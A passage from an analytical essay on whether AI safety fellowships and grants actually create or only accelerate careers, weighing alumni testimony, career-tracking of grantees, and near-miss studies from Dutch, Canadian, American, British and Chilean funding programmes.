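Chance plays a smaller part in Ryan Kidd's account. Kidd ranks seven influences, beginning with a university effective altruism group in Queensland and *The Precipice*, Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. Third is Icecone, a 2022 workshop that brought Kidd from Australia to Berkeley and introduced Kidd to future colleagues and funders. The MATS online reading group is fifth, an unsuccessful application to another research organisation is sixth, and the MATS research phase is seventh. Kidd now runs MATS and has reason to promote it, so the low ranking is probably sincere. But Kidd also says that the research phase began Kidd's career and that the offer to help run the programme would not have come without it. The low ranking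 therefore doesn't show that Kidd could have done without the research phase.

Julian Hazell works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, and once received a career grant from the same funder and a fellowship from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Hazell thinks Hazell would probably have ended up working on AI governance "eventually" and "regardless", but became useful much faster because of the support. This is the clearest claim of acceleration among the four, and Hazell makes it while recommending that more people do capacity-building.

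The four accounts support acceleration more than creation. Only Nanda describes a clear alternative career, and even Nanda had been around the ideas for years. Few people estimate the time saved. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that friends at Oxford led Brewer to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier. Jesse Hoogland told MATS that the research agenda of Timaeus, Hoogland's organisation, would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. Hobbhahn makes the clearest claim of creation, that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

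Chance encounters like Nadeau's are weaker evidence for a single programme than they seem. Suppose a student who already worries about AI will go to five retreats or reading groups, each with an independent 30% chance of leading to work in the field. The chance that at least one of them does is 83%. The student may later say truthfully that one weekend led to their career, but without that weekend the chance would still have been 76%, only 7 percentage points lower. Without any of the five events, the student would lose all 83 points. A story like Nadeau's is therefore stronger evidence for the whole network of groups and events than for the one retreat that happened to work.

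### Can people judge what they would have done?

These answers are useful only if people can estimate what would have happened to them without the support (Y0). Researchers have tested that ability in other fields, using programmes whose effects were measured in randomised trials.

Some people give a programme too much credit. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed participants in a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. McKenzie asked the winners to estimate their chance of having a running firm if they had lost, and the staff and sales it would have had. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Participants' answers could not even be used to tell which groups had benefited most.

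Other people give a programme too little credit. *A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2023) studied 905 young women in Nairobi who had applied for help starting a business. The researchers randomly offered some a programme of training, equipment and mentoring, and others a cash grant worth $239. In the second year, they asked both groups how likely they would have been to be self-employed without the help. They also asked both groups about 100 similar women who had received the help and 100 who had not.

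| | Training and mentoring | Cash grant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed after the offer | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| Self-employed in the control group | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Women's estimate of their own chance without help | 39.9% | 30.9% |
| True effect, in points | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Effect implied by estimates about themselves | −3.8 | 6.2 |
| Effect implied by estimates about similar women | 12.3 | 10.6 |

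The trained women's answers about themselves imply that they would have done slightly better without the programme, which in fact raised self-employment by 11 points. The women who got cash estimated its effect on them at about half its true size. Both groups were nearly right when they estimated the effects on other people. The true effects are adjusted for small differences between the groups.

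Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attribute the error largely to hindsight. After a woman trains as a hairdresser and opens a salon, she finds it hard to remember what she expected beforehand and comes to feel that she was always going to be an entrepreneur. An AI safety fellowship could easily have the same effect, since it also combines teaching with mentoring and gives people a new professional identity. Rose raised a similar worry that respondents to the 2020 survey may think they always believed what they believe now. Hazell may be right that AI governance work would probably have come anyway, or may be underrating the grant.

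American evidence suggests that the errors don't fully cancel out. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' assessments of three employment programmes with effects estimated from randomised trials. It found essentially no relationship for two of the programmes and a modest one for the third. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, an earlier paper by the same economists, looked more closely at one of these programmes. Participants' assessments were related to how much service they had received, how well they were doing, and how much their situation had improved since they joined, none of which is the same as the programme's effect.

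That is worrying for AI safety, because successful alumni of an intensive fellowship have received a lot of support, are doing well, and have come a long way since applying. On this evidence, we should expect them to praise the fellowship whether or not it changed anything. The comparison isn't perfect, since researchers who evaluate evidence for a living may judge their own lives more carefully than the average jobseeker.

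Funded people also have practical reasons to credit their funders generously, since a grantee who thought the money had made no difference would have little to gain from saying so. In 2023, Open Philanthropy again ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations it was funding. Bergal lists both as possible sources of bias and says the team tries to correct for them. Of the four people above, two now work for Coefficient Giving and a third runs an organisation it funds. These ties do not make their accounts dishonest.

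The Nairobi results suggest an easy way to improve on asking former fellows what they would have done without a fellowship. A programme could ask them to picture 100 applicants like themselves who were rejected and estimate how many now work on AI safety, then ask the same about 100 who were accepted and compare the two answers. Fellows would at least not have to imagine a different past for themselves. The method might work less well than in Nairobi, where the women could see how their neighbours were doing, because rejected applicants scatter across countries and industries.

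### Does early interest mean they would have come anyway?

Sceptics can point out that most of these people cared about AI risk before they received support, as 85 of BlueDot's 105 did, and infer that they would have entered the field anyway. This argument doesn't rely on anyone's guess about what would have happened without the support.

Early interest in AI risk surely raises the odds of a career in AI safety, but the testimonies show that people can have that interest without planning such a career. Nanda knew about AI risk for years and still expected to work in finance. Nadeau cared about the problem without knowing there was a field to join. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, worried about superintelligent AI from an early age but assumed it would not arrive within a lifetime. Kaufman thinks being around other students who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for seriously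 considering one.

BlueDot's figures have the same gap. About two years after the course, 219 of the 342 people were not working on AI safety, and BlueDot doesn't report how many of them had wanted to. If half had, about 110 people with the same ambition as the 85 had not fulfilled it, even with a course to help them, and interest would look like a poor predictor of entry. If only 20 had, interest would look close to sufficient, and the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

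Ability and connections, as well as interest, affect what people would have done without support. According to Rose, 61% of the 2020 respondents had studied or were studying at one of the world's top 15 universities. Their advantages made it easier to enter AI safety without a grant, but also to take a well-paid job elsewhere, as Nanda nearly did.

An applicant's prior interest in AI safety may itself be partly a result of early funding. The 2020 respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, about the age when student groups could reach many of them, and student groups were the most common answer in 2023. Rose estimates that two to four years often passed before respondents became involved enough for Open Philanthropy's advisers to recommend them. When MATS admits someone who is already committed to AI safety, it can't take credit for the commitment.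 But if that person became committed at a university group with a paid organiser, an earlier grant may deserve some of the credit.

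## What do the career records of funded people show?

A funder that checks the careers of everyone it funded can calculate a real success rate, but it still can't tell how those people would have fared without the money. Several people have traced whole groups of AI safety grantees or fellows, but none of them traced comparable applicants who were rejected.

### Two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund

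Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviewed the grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and on two forums where people in this community publish, then judged how the project had turned out. Sempere contacted very few people, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the work. Five grants, worth $195,000, were left unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest.

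| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which roughly fits if the total includes the five unrated grants. The 48% figure could change considerably because six of the 23 grants, which received more than a third of the money, had very little information. The rate is 65% without those six and 74% if all of them went well. Sempere was at first inclined to read a lack of online traces as failure, but follow-up showed that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

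Sempere compared each project with expectations, not with what would have happened without the grant, so even better information would not turn these ratings into estimates of the fund's effect. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), received $39,000. His videos' average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Miles already had a channel and an audience, and Sempere notes that he received about $12,000 a year from supporters. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated this grant only as successful as expected, but Matyuhin said the money had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. If that is right, the grant with the lower rating may have made more difference.

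Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better. Sempere took this to suggest a model in which people first show they can do the work by doing it for free, and later get paid. Sceptics would expect this pattern, since it means that some of the grantees' success was predictable before they were funded. But people with proven skills may also make the best use of a funded year. To separate the two explanations, Sempere would have needed to compare the grantees with rejected applicants who had similar track records.

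The review covers projects, some only loosely connected to AI, and gives no count of grantees who went on to lead safety work.

### One class of doctoral fellows

Such a count is possible for Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship because the funder published every fellow's name. Tracing a complete class also avoids selecting only the fellows who later succeeded. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) describes what each of the ten fellows in the 2020 class was working on at the time.

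| Fellow | Research in 2020 | Latest post on public record | Leads safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Components of safe AI | Executive director, Center for AI Safety | Yes |
| Ethan Perez | AI that can answer questions people cannot | Leads a research team at Anthropic | Yes |
| Peter Henderson | Robust decision-making; AI in law and governance | Assistant professor, Princeton | Partly |
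| Leqi Liu | Inferring human preferences from behaviour | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin | Partly |
| Dami Choi | Faster, more reliable training of neural networks | Technical staff, Transluce | Works in safety |
| Alex Tamkin | Systems that learn general-purpose representations | Research scientist, Anthropic | Works in safety |
| Stanislav Fort | Scientific understanding of deep learning | Founder and chief scientist, AISLE | No |
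| Cody Coleman | Cheaper machine learning | Chief executive, Coactive AI | No |
| Frances Ding | Reliable and equitable machine learning | Machine learning scientist, Genentech | No |
| Clare Lyle | Theory of how models generalise | Researcher, DeepMind (as of 2024) | No |

Two of the ten clearly lead safety work. Hendrycks heads an AI safety nonprofit, and MATS's *Ethan Perez* describes Perez's team as working on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to) and other safety areas.

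Henderson and Liu are harder to classify. Princeton University's *Peter Henderson* lists AI safety among several interests, including legal doctrine and better reasoning in AI models. Liu's overall goal, according to *Liu Leqi*, is "controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely", but Liu studies large language models more generally. The narrow definition of safety leadership gives a count of two, and including Henderson and Liu would raise it to four. AISLE sells software that finds and repairs security flaws, so Fort would make it five if defence against AI-assisted hacking counts as AI safety.

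Choi and Tamkin do safety work, though nothing public shows them leading it. *Dami Choi CV* records that Choi joined Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies advanced AI systems, in August 2024. FAR.AI's profile *Alex Tamkin* describes research on understanding and controlling large language models. The remaining three work in other areas. HumanX's *Cody Coleman* names Coleman as a founder of Coactive AI, and The Org's *Frances Ding* lists Ding at the biotechnology company Genentech. *Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* presents Lyle's work on why networks lose their ability to learn.

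A class of ten is too small to give a precise rate. If it were a random sample from a large pool of similar fellows, the share of leaders in that pool could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. There is also no way to tell whether two in ten is high, because nobody has traced the careers of the ten applicants who came closest to getting in.

The fellows' histories are better evidence about selection than the total. Both clear leaders cared about safety before the fellowship, so it can't have introduced either of them to the problem. Hendrycks was the only one of the ten whose 2020 profile listed safe AI as a research aim. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, Perez came across the subject on that organisation's website as an undergraduate and then read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

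The fellowship also didn't get the ten fellows into graduate school, because they were all already doctoral students. At least two had other support. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* mentions fellowships from both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, and Lyle was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. So Hendrycks, at least, would very probably have finished a doctorate on AI safety anyway. The fellowship may still have helped, for instance by giving fellows more freedom to choose their research. It also offered gatherings once or twice a year with people who shared their interests.

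Hendrycks and Ding were both at Berkeley, both had Jacob Steinhardt as an adviser, and both joined the same class of the fellowship. Hendrycks, who arrived with safety as a stated aim, now runs a safety organisation. Ding, who was interested in reliability and social impact, works in biotechnology. Two people can't settle much, but since both received the money, their earlier aims look more important here than the funding.

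When a participant in an online discussion described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, a member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff replied that they mostly were not. If so, the funder was not simply choosing people already committed to safety careers, and it could have had more influence on what they did. That weakens the simplest version of the sceptics' case. But the two fellows who clearly became safety leaders also have the best-documented earlier interest in safety, so the class offers little evidence that the fellowship produced safety leaders who would otherwise have done something else.

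Choi is the fellow most likely to have changed direction. In 2020 Choi was studying how to train networks faster and more reliably, and from 2022 to 2023 was a student researcher with Google's translation team. Choi then spent the first half of 2024 in the Astra Fellowship, another AI safety programme, before joining Transluce. Open Philanthropy's money, Astra and the arrival of ChatGPT could each have contributed to the change.

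Several members of the class also succeeded outside safety. Coleman and Fort founded companies, and Henderson and Liu became professors. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was good at finding people who would lead something. If so, the fellowship would deserve credit mainly for any influence it had on what they chose to lead.

The fellowship class cost about $2.3 million, or $1.15 million for each of its two clear leaders if the fellowship gets all the credit. If each of them had an 80% chance of leading safety work without the fellowship, it added an expected 0.4 leaders, at a cost of $5.75 million per leader.

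### Six hundred fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay compiled a much larger dataset of 647 profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS and GovAI. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay used AI tools for some of the data extraction, decided case by case whether a job counted as safety work, and calls the results directional.

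Clay found the profiles on LinkedIn, so the dataset leaves out anyone who doesn't mention a fellowship there. Clay estimates that it covers between a third and a half of all alumni. If it covers half, the share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing people are in the field, to 90%, if all of them are. If it covers a third, the range is 27% to 93%. The extremes are unlikely, but as in the alumni surveys, people who left the field are likely to be under-represented, so the true share is probably below the dataset's 80%. Some senior people may also have removed the fellowship from their profiles, perhaps to avoid unwanted messages, which would make the dataset understate the share.

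Programmes also share alumni. Of the 647 people in the data, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. About 20% of the alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another, and 15% of MATS alumni had done one before MATS. Fellowships' placement rates therefore double-count people, as funders' lists of successes do.

Even a complete and accurate count could not show what effect the fellowships had, because Clay has no comparable figure for rejected applicants. Clay lists the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway as an open question and has asked for collaborators to work on it. The profiles also cover both early and recent fellows, and they show who stayed in the field, not who came to lead it.

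### Seventeen programmes without a comparison

Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes in 2026 and found other gaps besides the missing comparison groups. Only two programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their results, two put caveats beside their headline figures, and one published a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or explain how it got the figure.

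Only AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to take a big step forward may not have needed the camp. Thomas-Walters thought that the richest programmes generally disclosed least. Kidd disputed that for MATS, which publishes a good deal, and suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. If Kidd is right about the motive, programmes publish careful evaluations when funders doubt them, and there will be least public evidence about the programmes that funders like best.

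The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to add for its next cohort.

Thomas-Walters proposes to fill the gap with the near-miss method. According to the audit, all 17 programmes score applicants, keep their contact details and reject most of them, although BlueDot made offers to most of its applicants in 2022. A researcher would use the old scores to find applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff, then check how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publications would be a second measure, and both are largely visible online, so nobody would have to fill in a survey. Because programmes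 collected the scores for admissions, they would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data.

The study depends on applicants near the line being similar. As evidence, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which compared an initial view of their promise with a later one. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so the senior researcher was about right on average but often wrong about individuals. The senior researcher initially considered the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

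A rough calculation shows how errors of that size affect a ranking. It assumes that the changes follow a bell curve and that one person's change is independent of another's. If two people start a tenth of a point apart, the lower one ends up ahead about 48% of the time. That falls to about 30% when they start one point apart and about 6% at three points. A score can therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones while giving almost no information about who deserved the last available place.

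One person made the ratings in retrospect, and they concern people already doing safety research. Panels reading application forms could judge more or less accurately. But if the errors are typical, they also weaken a strong version of the sceptics' argument, because funders who can't tell which junior researchers will excel can't have filled their programmes with future leaders purely by good judgement. Selection could still have a large effect through who applies. A near-miss study accounts for this well, since everyone in it applied.

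### Would the study work?

The most important of the critics' objections is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. One person who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, said that the top three in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant, the last admitted, with the 16th, the first rejected, would leave out those top three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a way into AI safety without help, so a programme may make the most difference for applicants near the admission threshold.

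That reply is only partly convincing, because a small change to an exceptional career can matter more than a large change to an ordinary one. Suppose a star would produce 100 units of useful work in the field. A programme that raises the star's chance of entering it by 5 percentage points adds 5 units. If the programme raises a marginal applicant's chance by 50 points, but that person would produce only 4 units, it adds 2. The objection therefore limits what the study can show, as it does for any near-miss comparison. How much it does so depends on whether future stars get the top scores, and the evidence on that conflicts. The same ML4Good selector could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth, but the two best of the 60 junior researchers had looked unremarkable.

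Most individual programmes are too small for the study. MATS had 60 places in the cohort Thomas-Walters considered, ARENA (a technical training course) had 30, and LASR Labs had 12 to 16. Thomas-Walters acknowledges this and proposes pooling several programmes. If all 17 supplied ten people from each side of the line, the study would have 170 in each group, about enough to detect a difference between 50% and 35% in a simple comparison. Adjusting for scores would require more people, as would studying leadership, which is much rarer than employment. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who become leaders, researchers would need over 400 people in each group. Pooling would therefore make it possible to study who enters the field, but probably not who comes to lead it, and it would not give separate results for each programme.

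Kidd objected that MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading appointments, take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme, and that every cohort matters because human-level AI may be only a few years away. This is a serious argument against a new randomised trial that would make some cohorts weaker. It barely applies to a study of past applicants, whose careers have already unfolded, and does not apply at all to people who applied before ChatGPT.

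Kidd also pointed out that mentors at MATS volunteer their time, choose their own fellows, and would not accept people assigned by lottery. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past decisions would not ask them to. But the method needs a score cut-off, and a mentor who chooses a lower-scoring applicant after an impressive conversation does not follow it. Researchers could still compare fellows with finalists whom a mentor almost chose, though they would have to guess how much the mentors knew. Of all the objections, this is the one that could defeat the proposed design at MATS even if the numbers were large, but it would not affect programmes that score applicants centrally and stick to the scores.

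Something similar could happen with panels. Someone with experience of technical hiring described a round that failed because the panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, which the final scores hid. Programmes can check for this by comparing assessors' scores for the same application. Random disagreement does no harm, and even makes applicants near the funding cutoff more comparable. But if the meaning of the scores changed between rounds, pooling them without adjusting for the change would do harm.

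According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. Kidd thinks they may be better than an outsider's work because judging a programme's value requires a deep understanding of AI safety research. That is plausible for deciding which research matters, but finding out whether rejected applicants got jobs in the field doesn't require that expertise. The investigations would not replace a near-miss study unless they traced those applicants. Thomas-Walters has asked for the investigations to be published. A near-miss study could also be compromised by secrecy, since a programme might analyse the data privately and release the results only if they looked good. Participants in the debate recommended publishing the definitions and analysis plan in advance, and having someone who doesn't know which applicants got in classify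 their careers.

A researcher could apply the same method to the AI Fellowship if its funder still has the rankings. The ten runners-up of 2020 would be as easy to look up as the ten fellows, and the same goes for the other four classes. With about 40 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to 30% in the share who lead safety work. An effect of that size is possible if the fellowship did what its strongest supporters believe.

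## What happened to people who narrowly missed support in other fields?

Nobody has compared the AI Fellowship's members with its runners-up, but researchers have made similar comparisons for grants to young scientists, a government programme for start-ups, and places at elite American universities. Several of these studies look for a Matthew effect, an idea introduced by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1968, in which early success brings further success even when the winner was no better than the loser. If the effect exists in AI safety, a funder that chose between two equally good applicants in 2019 may have decided which of them is a leader in the field today.

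### A Dutch grant that came down to a rank or two

The clearest evidence comes from the Netherlands. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates. The University of Amsterdam reports that the Dutch research council, NWO, received just over 4,000 proposals between 2002 and 2008. Committees scored and ranked them, and every winner had a higher score than every loser, so nobody could bypass the ranking to fund an applicant. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

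| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The mid-career grant is the Vidi, worth up to €800,000. The winners' greater success in getting it doesn't seem to reflect ability. If small differences in talent produced large differences in later success, there should have been large gaps between neighbouring ranks all the way up the ranking, but the only one was at the funding line. People ranked third and fourth above the line did about as well as those ranked first and second above it.

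The gap in later grants between narrow winners and near misses also widened, from an average of €40,000 after four years to about €180,000 after eight. By then the winners had received more than twice as much as the near misses, not counting the Veni itself. The best applicants were about €450,000 ahead of the worst, so the gap at the funding cutoff accounts for 40% of that difference. Much of the rest presumably reflects differences among the applicants themselves.

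Professorships are the most relevant outcome for a report on leadership, but the evidence for them is weaker. The 9-point difference is statistically significant only at the 5% level. It was also measured 10 to 16 years after the competition, and some near misses may have become professors since. Part of the effect could therefore be that winners became professors sooner, although waiting an extra five years for a chair still means losing a good part of a senior career.

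Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding line in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two, so the grant did not make the winners measurably better researchers. Later committees may have been impressed by the first grant, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal. But many of the near misses stopped competing. They were less likely to apply for a Vidi, although they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad.

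The table allows a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Of the near misses who applied for a Vidi, 25% won one (10 of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 of 59). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners but kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10%. That would close 5 of the 16 points between the groups. If the extra applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate, it would close about 8 points. So giving up explains roughly 30 to 50% of the effect, or less if the people who gave up had the weakest ideas.

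This complicates the use of near misses as a stand-in for people without funding, because near misses were also rejected, which may have discouraged them. Suppose that 50% of both groups would have applied for a Vidi if the Veni had never existed, and that winning a Veni raised this to 59% while losing lowered it to 40%. The gap between the groups is 19 points, but only 9 come from the grant, and the other 10 come from the effect of losing. The 19-point gap is the right estimate for a funder deciding whether to make one more award, since that award also spares someone a rejection, but it overstates how different the field would have been without the funder.

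### The same test at six funders

Because the Dutch result was so striking, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat it on a much larger scale. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. It came out as a working paper in June 2025, and *eLife* published it later that year as a reviewed preprint with the referees' reports.

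| Applicants | Won later funding after early success | Won later funding after early rejection | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all six funders | 26% | 15% | 11 |
| Near the line, all six funders | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| Near the line, Luxembourg | 46% | 14% | 32 |
| Near the line, Austria | 19% | 15% | 4 |
| Near the line, Canadian health research agency | 38% | 50% | −12 |

The first two rows come close to measuring selection directly. Among all early-career applicants, those who were funded were 11 percentage points more likely to win funding later. Near the funding line, where funded and rejected applicants had similar records, the rounded percentages differ by only 2 points, and Traag and colleagues estimate the effect at about 3. That leaves 8 or 9 of the 11 points, or roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the raw gap, attributable to selection.

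That share is approximate. With 1,699 applicants near the line, a difference of this size could arise by chance (p = 0.087, which in this study means about a 9% probability that the true difference is zero or goes the other way). A rough 95% range for the effect, calculated from the group sizes, is −1 to 6 points. Selection would explain a little under half of the gap if the effect were 6 points, and all of it if the effect were −1. The subtraction is also valid only if the effect near the line applies to every grantee, which it may not.

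Even so, the effect is far smaller than the 16 points in the Netherlands. One reason may be that few of these funders had a strict cut-off. Panels discussed the applications after reviewers had scored them, so Traag and colleagues estimated a cut-off and took the five funded and five rejected applicants closest to it. Something that swayed a panel might also have influenced later decisions, though the two groups were nearly identical in age, publications and citations. The Dutch result may also have been unusually large, as first reports of an effect often are.

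Funders' policies may explain some of the variation. Luxembourg's research fund, FNR, has a culture of encouraging grantees to apply again, and it had by far the largest effect, though in a small sample. The Canadian health agency offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who just miss out, and its near misses did better than its winners, although that difference could easily be chance. FNR has since introduced merit certificates for proposals that were good enough to fund but that it couldn't afford.

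Traag and colleagues also examined how early success leads to later funding, using a statistical model that infers each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. This let them look beyond applicants near the funding line. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. Reviewers did not score previously funded people any higher, and may have scored them slightly lower. The 24% higher rate of applying would by itself raise an 18% chance of later funding to 22%. That is a larger difference than the one seen near the line, so it can be explained without supposing that committees favour past winners.

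Bol and colleagues thought that committees favoured previous winners, and the higher success rate of Dutch winners who applied for a Vidi fits that view. The larger study makes it less likely that committees do this in general. But that study follows people only within a single funder, so it counts a rejected applicant who later won money elsewhere as having won nothing. If rejected applicants are more likely than winners to try other funders, even the small effect near the cutoff is an overestimate.

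### Does early failure make people stronger?

A well-known American study seems to show the opposite. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Of these applicants, 561 narrowly won the grant and 623 narrowly missed it. Among papers published in the five years after applying, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, against 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself appeared to have improved the people who persevered.

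If that were right, rejected AI safety applicants might have ended up doing better work than the people who got the grants. But the comparison covers only people who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss added 12.6 percentage points to the chance of disappearing from it permanently within ten years. Wang and colleagues knew this might have left only the best of the near misses, so they removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near misses still outperformed the remaining winners.

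Traag and colleagues argue that this correction may not be enough because of collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence. Here, the collider is whether a scientist applies for funding again, which depends on whether they won the first time and how well their research is going. Winners may apply again regardless, whereas losers may do so only if their work has gone well. Studying only the people who applied again will therefore make the losers look better, even if losing didn't help them.

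An invented example shows why removing the weakest winners does not solve this. There are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. Each group has 20 outstanding scientists, 30% of whose papers are highly cited, and 80 ordinary ones, 10% of whose papers are. Everyone writes the same number of papers and the decision doesn't affect anyone's work, so the true average is 14% in both groups. Sixty winners come back, more or less at random, so 12 are outstanding, 48 are ordinary, and their average is still 14%. All 20 outstanding near misses come back but only 30 ordinary ones do, so their average is 18%. Dropping 10 ordinary winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' average only to 14.8%. Losing still appears to have helped, because dropping ordinary winners does not replace the 8 outstanding ones who didn't come back.

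The larger dataset fits this explanation fairly well. Among people near the line who applied again, those first rejected were cited more in the meantime than the winners, at 6.35 times their field's average compared with 3.90. Among everyone near the line, whether or not they applied again, the two groups had about the same citations after the first decision. The advantage also vanished when Traag and colleagues looked at later applications made after ten years instead of five. One referee of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* notes that the Austrian funder alone seems to account for the whole result.

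Wang and colleagues compared the earlier records of the winners and losers who stayed in the system and found no difference, which is evidence against the idea that only the best losers had survived. But people may decide whether to stay based on how their work goes after the rejection, which earlier records can't show. The replication did not include NIH data, so it has not refuted the American finding, but selection still looks like the better explanation.

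Collider bias could easily mislead people in AI safety too. The rejected applicants known in the field are mostly the ones who stayed and did well. Ryan Kidd, for example, lists an unsuccessful application among the things that helped. Citing such people as evidence that rejection does no harm leaves out everyone who took another job. The higher dropout rate among near misses avoids this problem because it is calculated from everyone who applied.

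### When the losers found other money

How much a grant matters should depend on what happens to people who don't get it. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used every application for a standard NIH grant between 1980 and 2000, including those from established scientists. They estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Their explanation is that researchers who lose one grant find another, so the comparison is largely between people with NIH money and people with other funding. They don't conclude that money is useless to scientists, and NIH grants as a whole could still have produced a great deal of research.

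The junior scientists in the study by Wang and colleagues caught up slightly differently. In the first five years, the near misses received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH, much less than one grant, and in the next five years the difference disappeared. They had not made up the shortfall with more money from other funders, so they seem to have applied to the NIH again and won grants.

British evidence suggests that people who miss out on one early-career award can find it hard to win another elsewhere. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied people who applied for early-career awards from the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Of the 451 who reached the final stage and lost, only 45 were known to have won an early-career award from another funder. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded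 those 45, then weighted the remaining losers to resemble the 408 winners in age, earlier publications, past income and other characteristics. Winners later brought in more research income. Overall they did not publish more or get more citations, although women who won were cited more often than women who lost.

Leaving out the 45 losers who won awards elsewhere brings the comparison closer to the one that matters for early funding as a whole, between having an award and having none from anybody. But those 45 were probably among the best of the losers, so the losers who remained had worse prospects, and the estimated effect on income may be too high. Weighting is also less reliable than a comparison at a strict cut-off.

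### Cash alone and cash with coaching

Some early recipients of AI safety funding got only a stipend, while others also got a mentor, a cohort and introductions. Start-Up Chile, a programme the Chilean government launched in 2010, also offered both money alone and money with further support. It gave each accepted start-up about $40,000 and a shared office for six months. About a fifth of them, chosen through a pitching competition, also got what *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) calls schooling. These start-ups had monthly half-hour meetings with staff, fellow founders and industry experts, set themselves goals and had to account for their progress. They also met prominent guests and got publicity.

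Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared start-ups on either side of the cutoff in each of the two competitions. At the first cutoff, which decided entry to the programme, they found no evidence that the cash and office space helped firms to raise money, grow or survive. At the second, they found that schooling on top of the basic support raised the chance of getting further finance by 21%. It also tripled the average capital raised, from about $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, over almost five years.

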